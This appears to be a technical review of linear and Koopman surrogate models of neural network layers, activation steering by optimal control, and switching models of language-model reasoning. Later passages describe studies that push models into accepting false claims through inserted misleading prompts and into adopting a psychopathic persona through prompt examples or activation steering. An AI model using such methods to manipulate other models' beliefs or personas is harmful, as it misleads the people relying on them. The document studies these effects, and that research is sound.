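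Most nonlinear networks don't allow such a short list. If unit 1 instead followed $y_1' = 0.9\,y_1 + y_1^2$, the next value of its square would include $y_1^3$ and $y_1^4$, which would need their own variables, and so on without end. A finite list is therefore only an approximation, and its variables can become inconsistent with one another during a long rollout. *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* proposes periodically decoding the latent variables into a state and encoding it again to make long rollouts more accurate. In the example, this would correct $(2, 1, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 4)$.

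### Learning the lift and editing the linear part

A Koopman autoencoder learns which variables to use. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) trained one to predict a network's second-to-last layer from its first. A small neural network encodes the first layer's activity as latent variables, a matrix advances them, and another small network decodes the result. The training penalises errors in reconstruction and prediction, both in the latent variables and in the decoded activity. It also encourages the encoder to preserve the shape of the data.

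They studied two residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. One sorted points in a yin-yang pattern into three classes, and the other recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To measure the surrogate's accuracy, they passed its prediction to the original network's final layer:

| Data | Width of network | Latent variables | Network's accuracy | Accuracy with surrogate |
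|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin-yang | 10 | 20 | 99.31% | 98.75% |
| MNIST | 784 | 800 | 99.03% | 98.53% |

In both cases the surrogate has more variables than a layer of the network. The high accuracy is also weaker evidence for linear dynamics than it seems. The MNIST encoder has about 1.6 million weights, compared with 640,000 in the matrix, so it could do much of the classification itself.

Aswani and Jabari divided the matrix's update into smaller steps and compared them with the network's layers. As digits pass through the network, separate clusters of activity merge. The surrogate's intermediate steps showed the same trend, even though it was fitted without data from the middle layers. This is encouraging, but the surrogate could match the number of clusters without matching the activity itself.

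Aswani and Jabari then edited the matrix to make the surrogate forget one class. They found the cluster of latent states for that class, used the inverse matrix to trace it back to the corresponding inputs, and changed the matrix to send those inputs elsewhere, such as sending the digit 4 to the cluster for 9. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to zero for each of the three digits they tried, and they report no effect on the remaining classes. The yin-yang edits worked poorly, leaving accuracy on the targeted classes between 63% and 85%, which they attribute to less compact clusters.

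These edits changed the surrogate that had replaced the network's middle layers. The original layers were unchanged, and the method provides no rule for converting the edited matrix into new weights for them. The experiment therefore shows that the surrogate is easy to edit, but doesn't test whether it can predict the effects of an intervention in the original network. The earlier *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory* (Aswani, Jabari and Shafique, 2026) also replaced layers of a small yin-yang network with linear models and studied the resulting decision boundary.

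### Lifting language models

Lifting may not be needed where a network's layers are already almost linear. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single matrix to all of a language model's layer transitions on questions about one subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, this matrix predicted the next layer's state with an average error of about 18% of the state's size. Nettasinghe and Joseph instead compute a separate matrix for each layer, around a particular prompt.

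Much of this accuracy comes from how little each layer changes the state. On five subjects, the matrix had an error of 0.190, while predicting no change gave 0.245. The best nonlinear lift using Gaussian functions had an error of 0.64. One matrix also explained none of the variation in the first layer transition. These errors are for single steps from the true state, without interventions, so they don't measure how errors accumulate in a rollout or how the model responds to an intervention.

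*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) compared a Koopman model with interventions in a language model. It treated what attention brings in from other tokens as an input to the dynamics, and calculated the modes (eigenvectors) of the lifted update matrix. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct name, these modes predicted the effects of removing activity better than random directions did, but worse than the simpler principal components, the directions in which activity varies most.

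Lifting also makes a surrogate harder to interpret. Each of the eight nodes in Langdon and Engel's circuit has a known meaning, but the 800 variables of the MNIST autoencoder don't. Choosing the variables by hand quickly becomes impractical, since including every product of two activations in a 100-unit network would add 5,050 variables. Even in the three-variable example, the mode that shrinks by a factor of 0.81 is $(0, 1, 1)$, which combines unit 2 with the square of unit 1. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the eigenvalues of such a model can be recovered reliably from data and don't depend on the choice of coordinates. They conclude that this makes the eigenvalues useful for identifying a model, but doesn't make the modes a readable explanation of how the model works.

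## Linear models of how transformer layers pass on an intervention

Nettasinghe and Joseph use a separate matrix for each layer to try to predict how much adding a small vector to one token before one layer changes a score calculated from the last layer.

### The last token's path

The state $y_\ell$ is the vector of the prompt's last token before layer $\ell$, and the earlier tokens stay frozen. Nettasinghe and Joseph study the GPT-2 family of language models, in which each token receives information only from the tokens before it. Changing the last token therefore doesn't affect the earlier ones, so freezing them introduces no error within a single pass through the layers. The restriction to one token matters once the model continues the text, because each new token receives information from the altered one.

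For a small departure $\delta y$ from the operating trajectory, the linear model is

$$\delta y_{\ell+1} \approx A_\ell\,(\delta y_\ell + u_\ell v_\ell),$$

where $A_\ell$ is the Jacobian, $v_\ell$ is a direction of length one, and the dose $u_\ell$ is the strength of the push along it. GPT-2-large has 36 layers and 1,280 activations per token, so each $A_\ell$ has 1,280 rows and columns.

Each direction is the usual steering vector for that layer, the difference between the last token's average states on two kinds of text, scaled to length one. The output is the component of the final state along the final direction, $z = v_L^T y_L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Applying the linear rule layer after layer gives the gain of a dose before layer $k$:

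$$g_k = v_L^T A_{L-1} \cdots A_{k+1} A_k\, v_k$$

This is the chain rule of calculus, so on a given prompt it becomes exact as the dose shrinks to zero. The surrogate approximates this product with much smaller matrices.

### Choosing 32 directions

At each layer, the surrogate keeps only the 32 components of $\delta y_\ell$ along the columns of a matrix $P_\ell$. The first column is the concept direction $v_\ell$. A surrogate that kept only this column would miss activity that moves into other directions and later returns to the concept direction. Suppose one layer turns a push of 1 along the concept direction into 0.6 along that direction and 0.8 along another. If the next layer passes on the 0.6 unchanged and adds half of the 0.8 back to the concept direction, the output along that direction rises by $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$, but the one-column surrogate predicts 0.6.

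The other 31 columns therefore come from the directions that an injected vector excites. A vector $v_\ell$ added before layer $\ell$ becomes $A_\ell v_\ell$ after it. Nettasinghe and Joseph average this result over 128 prompts, pass it through averaged Jacobians, and make the resulting vectors perpendicular to the next concept direction and to one another. This gives a Krylov basis, a set of directions built by repeatedly applying a system's matrices to a starting vector. Replacing these 31 columns with random ones made the predictions worse, especially on the harder tasks. Accuracy improved as the number of latent variables increased from very small values, then levelled off.

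The predicted gain follows the injected vector through the surrogate:

$$g_k \approx C\,\bar{A}_{L-1} \cdots \bar{A}_{k+1}\,\bar{B}_k$$

$\bar{B}_k$ gives the latent variables just after layer $k$ for a dose of 1, and each $\bar{A}_\ell$ maps them through one more layer. The readout $C = v_L^T P_L$ picks out the first latent variable, because the first column of $P_L$ is $v_L$ and the others are perpendicular to it.

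The matrices differ from prompt to prompt, so Nettasinghe and Joseph calculate the gain for each prompt and then average the gains. Averaging the matrices first would give a different answer. If two layers each multiply a push by 1 on one prompt and by 3 on another, the gains are 1 and 9, which average 5. Averaging the factors first gives $2 \times 2 = 4$.

### How closely the gains match

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested ten tasks. Four concern the sentiment of reviews, and four concern toxicity, hate speech, offensive language and irony in online comments and tweets. The other two are answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and judging how one sentence relates to another. Each review prompt ends with "Overall, I feel", so the last token comes just before an opinion.

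For every task, they used three separate sets of prompts, each with equal numbers from the two classes. They used the first set to find the concept directions, the second to compute the Jacobians, and the third to measure gains in the real network. To measure a gain, they added $0.1\,v_k$ before layer $k$, subtracted the same vector in a second run, and divided the difference between the two average outputs by 0.2.

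On GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.99 or 1.00 for every task shown. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layers, while on others it stayed high across the middle and late layers or went up and down. Always steering at the last layer would therefore be a poor rule.

Rank correlation checks only whether the surrogate ranks the layers correctly by gain. This is an easy test when the gain rises steadily with depth, because using the layer's number as the prediction would also score close to 1.00. Tasks where the gain plateaus or dips are a harder test. In the best cases, the predicted and measured curves almost coincide on the plots, which suggests that the surrogate also gets the size of the gains right.

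The curves are averages over prompts, so the agreement doesn't show how well the surrogate predicts the gain for any one prompt. The experiment mainly tests whether 32 directions preserve the gain given by the full-size Jacobians, and whether the average carries over to new prompts from the same task. It is less a test of linearity, because for small enough doses the chain rule guarantees that the full-size Jacobians give the right gain. Better evidence that the response is linear is that agreement stayed high over a broad range of the doses tested, which ran from 0.01 to 0.5.

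### One variable is enough for one prompt

The small number of latent variables is less surprising than it looks. If the question concerns a single output on a single prompt, one latent variable predicts the effect of every small push exactly. Let

$$w_k^T = v_L^T A_{L-1} \cdots A_k, \qquad x_k = w_k^T\,\delta y_k .$$

The vector $w_k$ holds the effect that each activation before layer $k$ will eventually have on the output. After a dose $u_k$ along $v_k$,

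$$x_{k+1} = w_{k+1}^T A_k(\delta y_k + u_k v_k) = w_k^T(\delta y_k + u_k v_k) = x_k + g_k u_k .$$

The latent variable changes only when someone intervenes, and after the last layer it equals the change in the output. Like the weighted sum that satisfied closure in the network of two linear units, it weights activity by the effect that activity will have later. This holds for any differentiable network, however complicated its layers are.

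The vectors $w_k$ also take little compute to obtain. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives all of them in one backward pass through the network. Multiplying each by $v_k$ gives the exact small-dose gain at every layer for that prompt. Predicting one output on one prompt is therefore not enough reason to build a surrogate.

Nettasinghe and Joseph provide evidence that one set of 32 directions per layer works for many prompts. The chain rule doesn't guarantee this, because the vector $w_k$ generally changes with the prompt.

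### Agreement across three model sizes

With the number of latent variables fixed at 32, the agreement improved with the size of the network:

| Model | Layers | Activations per token | Mean rank correlation | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

These are averages over the tasks and three random seeds. The surrogate fits the largest model better than the smallest, even though it keeps only 2.5% of the dimensions in the largest and about 4% in the smallest.

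Nettasinghe and Joseph call this a scaling principle, but three models are limited evidence for one. Most of the improvement comes between the second and third models, and not every task follows the trend. Some were already predictable in the smaller models, while others improved sharply only in the largest. Width and depth also increase together in this family, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that greater width may make the Jacobians more stable, or that larger models may have cleaner concept directions, but say their results don't prove either explanation.

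### Spreading a dose over several layers

Once the gains are known, it is easy to find the doses that shift the output by a target amount $\Delta$ with the least energy, which Nettasinghe and Joseph measure as the sum of the squared doses. Let $h$ be the vector of predicted gains and $u$ the vector of doses, each with one entry per layer. The output shifts by $h^T u$, so the problem is to minimise $\lVert u \rVert^2$ subject to $h^T u = \Delta$.

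Any list of doses is the sum of a part proportional to $h$ and a part perpendicular to $h$. The perpendicular part adds to the cost but doesn't move the output, so the best schedule leaves it out. Setting $u = c\,h$ gives $c\lVert h \rVert^2 = \Delta$, and therefore

$$u^* = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\Delta^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

Each layer gets a dose in proportion to its gain. For example, take three layers with gains 1, 2 and 2 and a target shift of 0.9:

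| Schedule | Doses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Equal doses | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.097 |
| Best single layer | 0, 0.45, 0 | 0.20 |
| Worst single layer | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.81 |

Equal doses need only 8% more energy here because the gains are similar. Nettasinghe and Joseph applied the surrogate's proportions to GPT-2-large and searched for the smallest overall strength that reached each target. Equal doses generally needed more energy than the surrogate's schedule, often two to five times as much. Steering only at the last layer frequently took ten times as much, and early or random single layers were often worse still. The surrogate's schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, for every task and target.

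These figures fit the formula. If the gain were equal in some layers and zero in the rest, an energy ratio between two and five would mean that between a fifth and a half of the layers had any gain. The doses differ less than these ratios suggest, since a fivefold reduction in energy reduces the overall size of the intervention by a factor of only about 2.2.

Because the experiment searched over strengths, it tested the proportions between doses and not their absolute sizes. The penalty also treats a dose of 0.1 as equally disruptive at every layer. If activations grow over the layers, as they do in Llama 3.1 8B, the same dose is a larger change relative to the activations in early layers. If the penalty for a dose $u_k$ at layer $k$ were $c_k u_k^2$, the best doses would be proportional to $h_k / c_k$.

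The target shifts were small, from 0.05 to 0.2, and the linear model may fail at larger doses. The output was a component of the hidden state, not text. The surrogate requires access to the network's weights, since Nettasinghe and Joseph compute the Jacobians from the network rather than learning them from recordings. They recommend checking every schedule on the full network and don't present the surrogate as a general law of how transformers compute.

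### Testing linearity on larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is small by current standards. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou studied eight newer open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their linear model also describes the last token and treats layers as time steps, but it keeps every dimension of the state. Their results are therefore evidence about whether layers are locally linear, but not about whether a few latent variables are enough.

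If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same at every state. Skifstad and colleagues therefore computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, from different prompts, and compared them in pairs. They scored each pair by comparing the directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest outputs, weighted by the size of those outputs. The score is 1 when the directions and output sizes match, and 0 when the directions are perpendicular.

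For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was more consistent, at about 0.5 in the middle layers. A Jacobian from one prompt is therefore a reasonable guide to another prompt in some layers but a rough one in others, even for related prompts.

The score also compares only the directions of a Jacobian's outputs and ignores the inputs that cause them, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires both. Suppose one matrix turns a push on unit 1 into activity in unit 3, and another turns a push on unit 2 into the same activity. The two matrices get a perfect score of 1, even though a push on unit 1 has an effect under only the first matrix.

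### Steering with feedback

Skifstad and colleagues use the linear model to choose interventions while the language model writes. The usual steering methods don't model the layers. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed that several of these methods amount to proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error. They argue that such corrections leave a lasting error when something keeps disturbing the system. To fix this, they add terms for the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, as many industrial controllers do.

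A linear-quadratic regulator, which Skifstad and colleagues adapt, also accounts for what the later layers will do. It minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances from a target state and the squared sizes of the interventions. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the choice at each layer takes into account how much a remaining error will add to the sum at later layers.

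Suppose a one-variable state is off target by 1, the next layer multiplies the error by $a$, and we can add a correction $u$ afterwards. Minimising $(a + u)^2 + u^2$ gives $u = -a/2$. The best correction is therefore −0.5 if the layer leaves the error unchanged ($a = 1$), −0.25 if it halves the error, and 0 if it removes the error. A controller that uses only the current error would apply the same correction in all three cases.

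In the full method, the target at layer $\ell$ is a value $\beta_\ell^*$ for the state's component along the concept direction. The user sets it by multiplying the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text by a strength $\lambda$. The intervention is now a whole vector:

$$u_\ell = (\beta_\ell^* - v_\ell^T y_\ell)\,K_\ell v_\ell$$

Skifstad and colleagues run the backward calculation for the matrix $K_\ell$ once, using Jacobians taken around the average states for the desired kind of text, and reuse the matrix for every prompt. The direction of the push is therefore fixed at each layer, while its size depends on how far the current state is from the target.

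Reusing $K_\ell$ introduces errors, and they derive a bound on how these errors build up:

$$\lVert \delta y_k \rVert \le \lVert \Phi_{k,1} \rVert\,\lVert \delta y_1 \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \lVert \Phi_{k,i+1} \rVert \left( \lVert \varepsilon_i \rVert + \tfrac{c_i}{2} \lVert \delta y_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

The first term is the initial departure from the average path, carried forward to layer $k$. Each layer $i$ adds two errors. The first, $\varepsilon_i$, arises because the layer's output for the average state isn't exactly the average of its outputs. The second comes from the layer's curvature, whose strength is $c_i$, and grows with the square of the departure. The matrices $\Phi$ describe how the remaining layers, with steering on, enlarge or shrink each error.

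The total error depends heavily on those matrices. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and halves earlier errors, the total never exceeds 0.02. If every layer instead enlarges earlier errors by 20%, the total is about 1.9 after 20 layers.

In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the bound held at every layer. This is a mild test, since Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature from the largest values they saw in similar runs. They note that a more cautious worst-case estimate is possible. The bound applies to departures in activity and does not cover the text the model writes.

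### Toxicity and the cost in fluency

In the steering experiments, Skifstad and colleagues evaluated the generated text. They had each model continue 1,000 prompts, repeated this five times, and counted toxic continuations with an automatic classifier. They also measured perplexity, a rough indicator of unnatural writing that is higher when another language model predicts the text less well.

One of their comparisons is especially useful here. A controller of the industrial kind, with no model of the layers, steered towards the same targets. The table compares the unsteered model, this simpler controller and the regulator based on Jacobians:

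| Model | Toxic (%): unsteered | Simple | Jacobian-based | Perplexity: unsteered | Simple | Jacobian-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 8.9 | 192 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 9.0 | 376 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
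| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

The Jacobian-based controller reduced toxicity in every model, usually leaving only a fraction of what the simpler controller left. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two reduced toxicity equally well, but the simpler one ruined the text. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference between the controllers was within measurement error, so the layer model may matter less there.

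Steering reduced fluency most in the smaller models. Perplexity more than doubled in Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with increases of 24% in Llama-3-8B and about 3% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Skifstad and colleagues couldn't explain why Qwen-2.5-3B did so much worse than other models of similar size. The concept directions also transferred to a second set of toxic comments, where steering reduced toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 7.18% to 0.24%.

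Steering can also harm other abilities. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, steering Qwen-2.5-32B towards truthful answers raised the share judged truthful from 57% to 87%, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83% to 75%. The controller limits the total size of the push, but even a small push can disturb something outside the target.

Successful steering is only indirect evidence that the linear model predicts well. The controller measures the state again at every layer and corrects the remaining error, so it can reach its target even with inaccurate Jacobians. Reaching the target in the hidden state also doesn't determine the behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories beginning "Once upon a time" towards a chosen concept, raising $\lambda$ changed how often the concept appeared, but the relationship differed between concepts.

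### Video models with 64 latent variables

Keeping every dimension is impossible for models that generate video. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, worked with Wan 2.1-14B, which generates a video from a text prompt by starting from random noise and removing it over several denoising steps. Each denoising step passes through all the layers, so they treated every layer of every denoising step as one time step in a long sequence. A short video has a state of about 88 million activations, so a single Jacobian would take up more than 30 million gigabytes.

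The method reduces the state to 64 latent variables. It uses pairs of prompts that differ mainly in one feature, such as nudity, and records the difference in activity within each pair. The 64 directions that capture most of these differences form the basis, which neighbouring layers and steps may share. The software doesn't need to store a full Jacobian, because it can multiply a Jacobian by one direction at a time.

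Hong and colleagues build this basis from directions in which activity differs when the feature is present, whereas Nettasinghe and Joseph's basis for GPT-2 uses directions that a push excites. The effect of a push can leave Hong and colleagues' 64 directions and still change the video later. Their error bound has a separate term for activity outside those directions, and they suggest monitoring how much of the average difference between the paired prompts the basis retains.

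For most layers and steps, the 64 directions captured a large part of the differences. The reduced Jacobians from 20 prompts were much closer to one another than random matrices were. Some of this similarity comes from the architecture, because every layer adds its result to the existing state, which puts an identity matrix in its Jacobian. Comparing the reduced Jacobians with the identity matrix would show how much of the similarity comes from the layers' own computations.

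In the main experiments, the controller added the same vector to the representation of every word in the prompt. GPT-4o then judged whether each video contained forbidden content. On prompts written to provoke such content, the average violation rate fell from 36.9% to 14.6%. The rate fell from 50% to 9.5% for pornography, but only from 71% to 37% for copyrighted material and trademarks. On a second model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, the average fell from 31.5% to 12.2%.

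The steered videos also moved further from the originals. On a scale where 1 means that descriptions of the steered and unsteered videos match in meaning, the average for Wan was 0.61, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for three other safety methods. Hong and colleagues say that removing harmful content sometimes requires larger changes, which is reasonable for a scene whose main content is gore. But with a score this low, it is hard to tell whether the intervention was precise or broad. The other methods also differ from Hong and colleagues' method in ways besides the layer model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the surrogate's contribution.

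### How layers respond to a large displacement

Linear models stay accurate for longer if the layers shrink departures from the normal path. Fernando and Guitchounts looked for this shrinkage in Llama 3.1 8B by moving the last token's state a long way. They found the two directions in which states vary most across prompts and layers, and placed a grid of points on the plane these directions span. They then overwrote the state with one point at a time, setting everything outside the plane to its average value.

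After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state tended to return towards its normal path in the plane. Displacements at layer 0 led to very variable paths, many of which ended far from the normal one. Displacements at layer 31 had an even larger effect. This is the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so the state had almost no room to recover.

The return in the middle layers suggests that Llama damps many departures, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used a single prompt as its reference and tracked only two of 4,096 dimensions. The earlier tokens kept their normal states, and attention could keep bringing in information from them. Later layers also add larger vectors, which can make an earlier displacement matter less without correcting it. Fernando and Guitchounts warn that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

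This result is compatible with the high gains that Nettasinghe and Joseph found in middle layers, because a network can damp changes in most directions and pass on a few of them almost intact. For example, a layer that multiplies one component of the state by 0.2 and another by 1 would appear to recover from a push along the first but not the second. A surrogate needs to represent which directions are damped and which are passed on, and a Jacobian contains this information for small pushes.

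### What the feed-forward part contributes

Each transformer layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Some mathematical theories of transformer dynamics include only attention, and a surrogate that did the same would be simpler. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, measured how much is lost by leaving out the feed-forward part in six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B.

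The researchers separated the state into its length and direction. A vector added to the state can change either or both. For each layer, they compared the change in direction that attention alone would cause with the actual change. The average cosine of the angle between the two was 0.59 in GPT-2 and 0.37 in Llama-3-8B, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Attention alone is therefore a poor predictor of how the state's direction changes, especially in Llama-3-8B.

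Mudarisov and colleagues then removed parts of the feed-forward output. Keeping only the component that turns the state raised the models' prediction loss by 0.07 to 1.72. Keeping only the component that changes the state's length raised it by 7.19 to 12.96, about as much as removing the whole output. Assuming the loss is in nats, the usual unit, an increase of 1.72 multiplies perplexity by about 5.6, so the changes in length aren't negligible in every model. The comparison is also uneven because length accounts for only one dimension and turning for all the others, so keeping only the length component discards nearly everything the feed-forward part computes.

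A third experiment bears more directly on how one might simplify a layer. Write $F_a$ for the attention part and $F_f$ for the feed-forward part. The feed-forward part normally receives the state after attention has changed it, but one can approximate the layer by giving both parts the same input:

$$y + F_a(y) + F_f\big(y + F_a(y)\big) \;\approx\; y + F_a(y) + F_f(y)$$

The approximation should work where attention's contribution barely changes the feed-forward output, so the researchers measured how sensitive that output is to attention in each layer. In GPT-2-large, replacing 18 of the least sensitive layers raised the loss by 0.02, while replacing four of the most sensitive ones raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, replacing eight insensitive layers raised the loss by 0.009, while replacing four sensitive ones raised it by 0.71.

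The approximate layer's response to a small push is given by its Jacobian, $I + J_a + J_f$, where $J_a$ and $J_f$ are the Jacobians of the attention and feed-forward parts. The real layer's Jacobian has an additional term, $J_f J_a$, for the part of the push that goes through attention and then the feed-forward part. A surrogate could drop this term in layers where it is small. In the experiment, the approximation preserved the model's ordinary predictions in some layers, but testing whether it also preserves the response to an intervention would require adding vectors to the state and comparing the gains.

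## Models of how a language model's behaviour develops over tokens

A linear model of the layers tracks the effect of an intervention through one pass of the network, which produces one token. Whether a language model refuses a request, or reasons its way into a mistake, depends on hundreds of passes. Surrogates for these behaviours therefore treat position in the text as time. Some researchers fit them to the model's hidden states as it writes, while others fit them to how often a behaviour occurs under different interventions.

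### Switching between several update rules

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treat each sentence as one time step. They recorded the final-layer state at the end of every sentence while eight language models, including Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, reasoned through questions in arithmetic, common sense and other subjects. After they dropped the smallest movements in this state from one sentence to the next, about 40,000 remained.

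A single linear rule predicted the next state with an $R^2$ of about 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, which suggested that different rules apply at different times. Carson and Reisizadeh therefore kept the 40 directions in which the states vary most, $x = Q^T y$, and fitted a switching linear model:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + M_k\,x_t + b_k + \text{noise}$$

Here $k$ is the current regime, which determines the matrix $M_k$, the offset $b_k$ and the size of the noise. A table gives the probability of switching from one regime to another after each sentence.

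Suppose one latent variable measures how far a model accepts a false claim. In the first regime, the variable moves halfway towards 0 with each sentence, and in the second it moves halfway towards 1. A single linear rule fitted to both would settle somewhere in the middle. In the switching model, the outcome depends on whether a switch happens, and even a small chance of one at each sentence adds up over a long text.

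The regimes are hidden, so the fitting procedure alternates between two stages. It first uses the current rules to calculate the probability that each recorded step belongs to each regime. It then refits each regime's rule by linear regression, weighting every step by that probability, and updates the probabilities of switching between regimes. Four regimes scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

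The 40 directions contain only about half the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose that number mainly to keep the computation manageable, and don't claim that reasoning stays within those directions. The noise term therefore covers the random choice of tokens, the activity outside the 40 directions, and the influence of earlier sentences, which the model can still attend to but a single sentence-end state leaves out.

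The switching model reached an $R^2$ of 0.68 on new trajectories according to the paper's text, or 0.74 according to its comparison table. The score fell to 0.58 with one regime instead of four. It was 0.60 with four regimes but no reduction to 40 directions, a lower score that Carson and Reisizadeh attribute to overfitting.

These one-step scores don't test a rollout, and they may also be too high. The surrogate predicts by averaging the regimes' rules, weighted by each regime's probability. Carson and Reisizadeh define those probabilities from the states so far, but the forward–backward algorithm they use to calculate them normally uses later states too. If it did so here, the surrogate had some information about the state it was predicting.

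The fitted rules carried over better to new tasks than to new models. A surrogate fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems scored 0.73 on other arithmetic problems and 0.65 on questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. On Mistral-7B, it scored 0.48 on arithmetic and 0.37 on the common-sense questions.

### Predicting when a model accepts misinformation

Carson and Reisizadeh also tried to predict a failure in which a model comes to endorse a false claim. They led Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT through about 50 sentences of reasoning on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories, sometimes inserting prompts that promoted a false claim. At each sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true, and divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". In most trajectories, this ratio either stayed near 0 or jumped towards 1.

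A surrogate with three regimes correctly predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma. A small recurrent network was correct in 68% and 65% of cases in the paper's table, but baselines in the text are as high as 78%, which would halve the surrogate's advantage for Llama. A more informative baseline would predict acceptance whenever someone had inserted misleading prompts, because the surrogate must beat it to show that it has learned anything about the dynamics.

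The simulated belief scores rose at about the same times as the real ones. Part of this agreement was built in, because Carson and Reisizadeh measured how far the misleading prompts moved the state in real trajectories and then added a displacement of that size to the surrogate's state. They never added it to the language model's activations, so the experiment changed the task inputs but didn't test an intervention on the network's activity.

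### Nudging one model towards another's dynamics

The closest thing to such a test is in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, where Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted switching models to four pairs of language models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version trained further in reasoning. Their encoder, a neural network, learns to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could create the appearance of lasting regimes. The differences between base and reasoning models remained when they trained the encoder on non-neighbouring sentences instead. When they shuffled the sentences, the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule, as it should if the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning.

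In all four pairs, the reasoning model's switches between regimes were further from random. Despite the paper's title, the regimes didn't always last longer. The chance of staying in the same regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-8B, but barely changed in two of the Qwen pairs.

Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their tests as causal. One shuffles the regime labels while keeping the fitted rules, which makes the predictions much worse. This confirms that the rules differ from one another, but the test changes only the surrogate, not the language model.

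In the other test, Harrasse and colleagues did intervene on the network, periodically nudging a base model's activations towards the transitions typical of the reasoning model. The base model then did better on difficult problems that it had consistently failed. Because they chose problems it failed, almost any disturbance that changed its answers could only help, so the improvement should be compared with that from a random nudge of the same size. The test also measures only whether the answers improve, and their main results include no score for how well the surrogate predicts a nudge's effect.

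The surrogate can also be used to choose between partly written solutions. The method generates four openings of up to a quarter of the permitted length, keeps the one that looks most promising, and generates further attempts before choosing an answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, it beat a standard method that votes among complete answers, and its average gain over all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The method is useful, but it requires only that the regimes correlate with success.

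Two other papers rely on correlation alone. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) fits one lifted linear model to correct answers and another to hallucinated ones, then classifies a new answer by comparing the two models' prediction errors. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) takes a similar approach to safe and unsafe responses. Both papers fit their models to token embeddings rather than the network's internal state, so the models have no variable that an intervention on the activations could change.

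### A formula for examples and steering

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) work from a language model's outputs. They study two ways of making the model adopt a persona, such as a psychopathic one: putting examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, and steering the model's activations. Each example presents a statement, asks "Is the following statement something you would say?" and gives the persona's answer, yes or no.

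The surrogate has one latent variable, the log-odds $x = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers the next question as the persona would. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 to 88%.

The derivation treats the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses: that the persona is answering ($c$), or that it isn't ($c'$). By Bayes' rule,

$$x = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(\text{examples} \mid c)}{p(\text{examples} \mid c')}.$$

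The first term is a constant $b$, the model's initial leaning. The second would grow in proportion to the number of examples $N$ if each counted equally. Earlier work on long prompts had found that later examples matter less, following a power law. If the $n$-th example adds $A\,n^{-\rho}$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the total is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\rho} \approx \int_0^N A\,n^{-\rho}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\rho}\,N^{1-\rho} = \gamma N^r, \qquad r = 1 - \rho.$$

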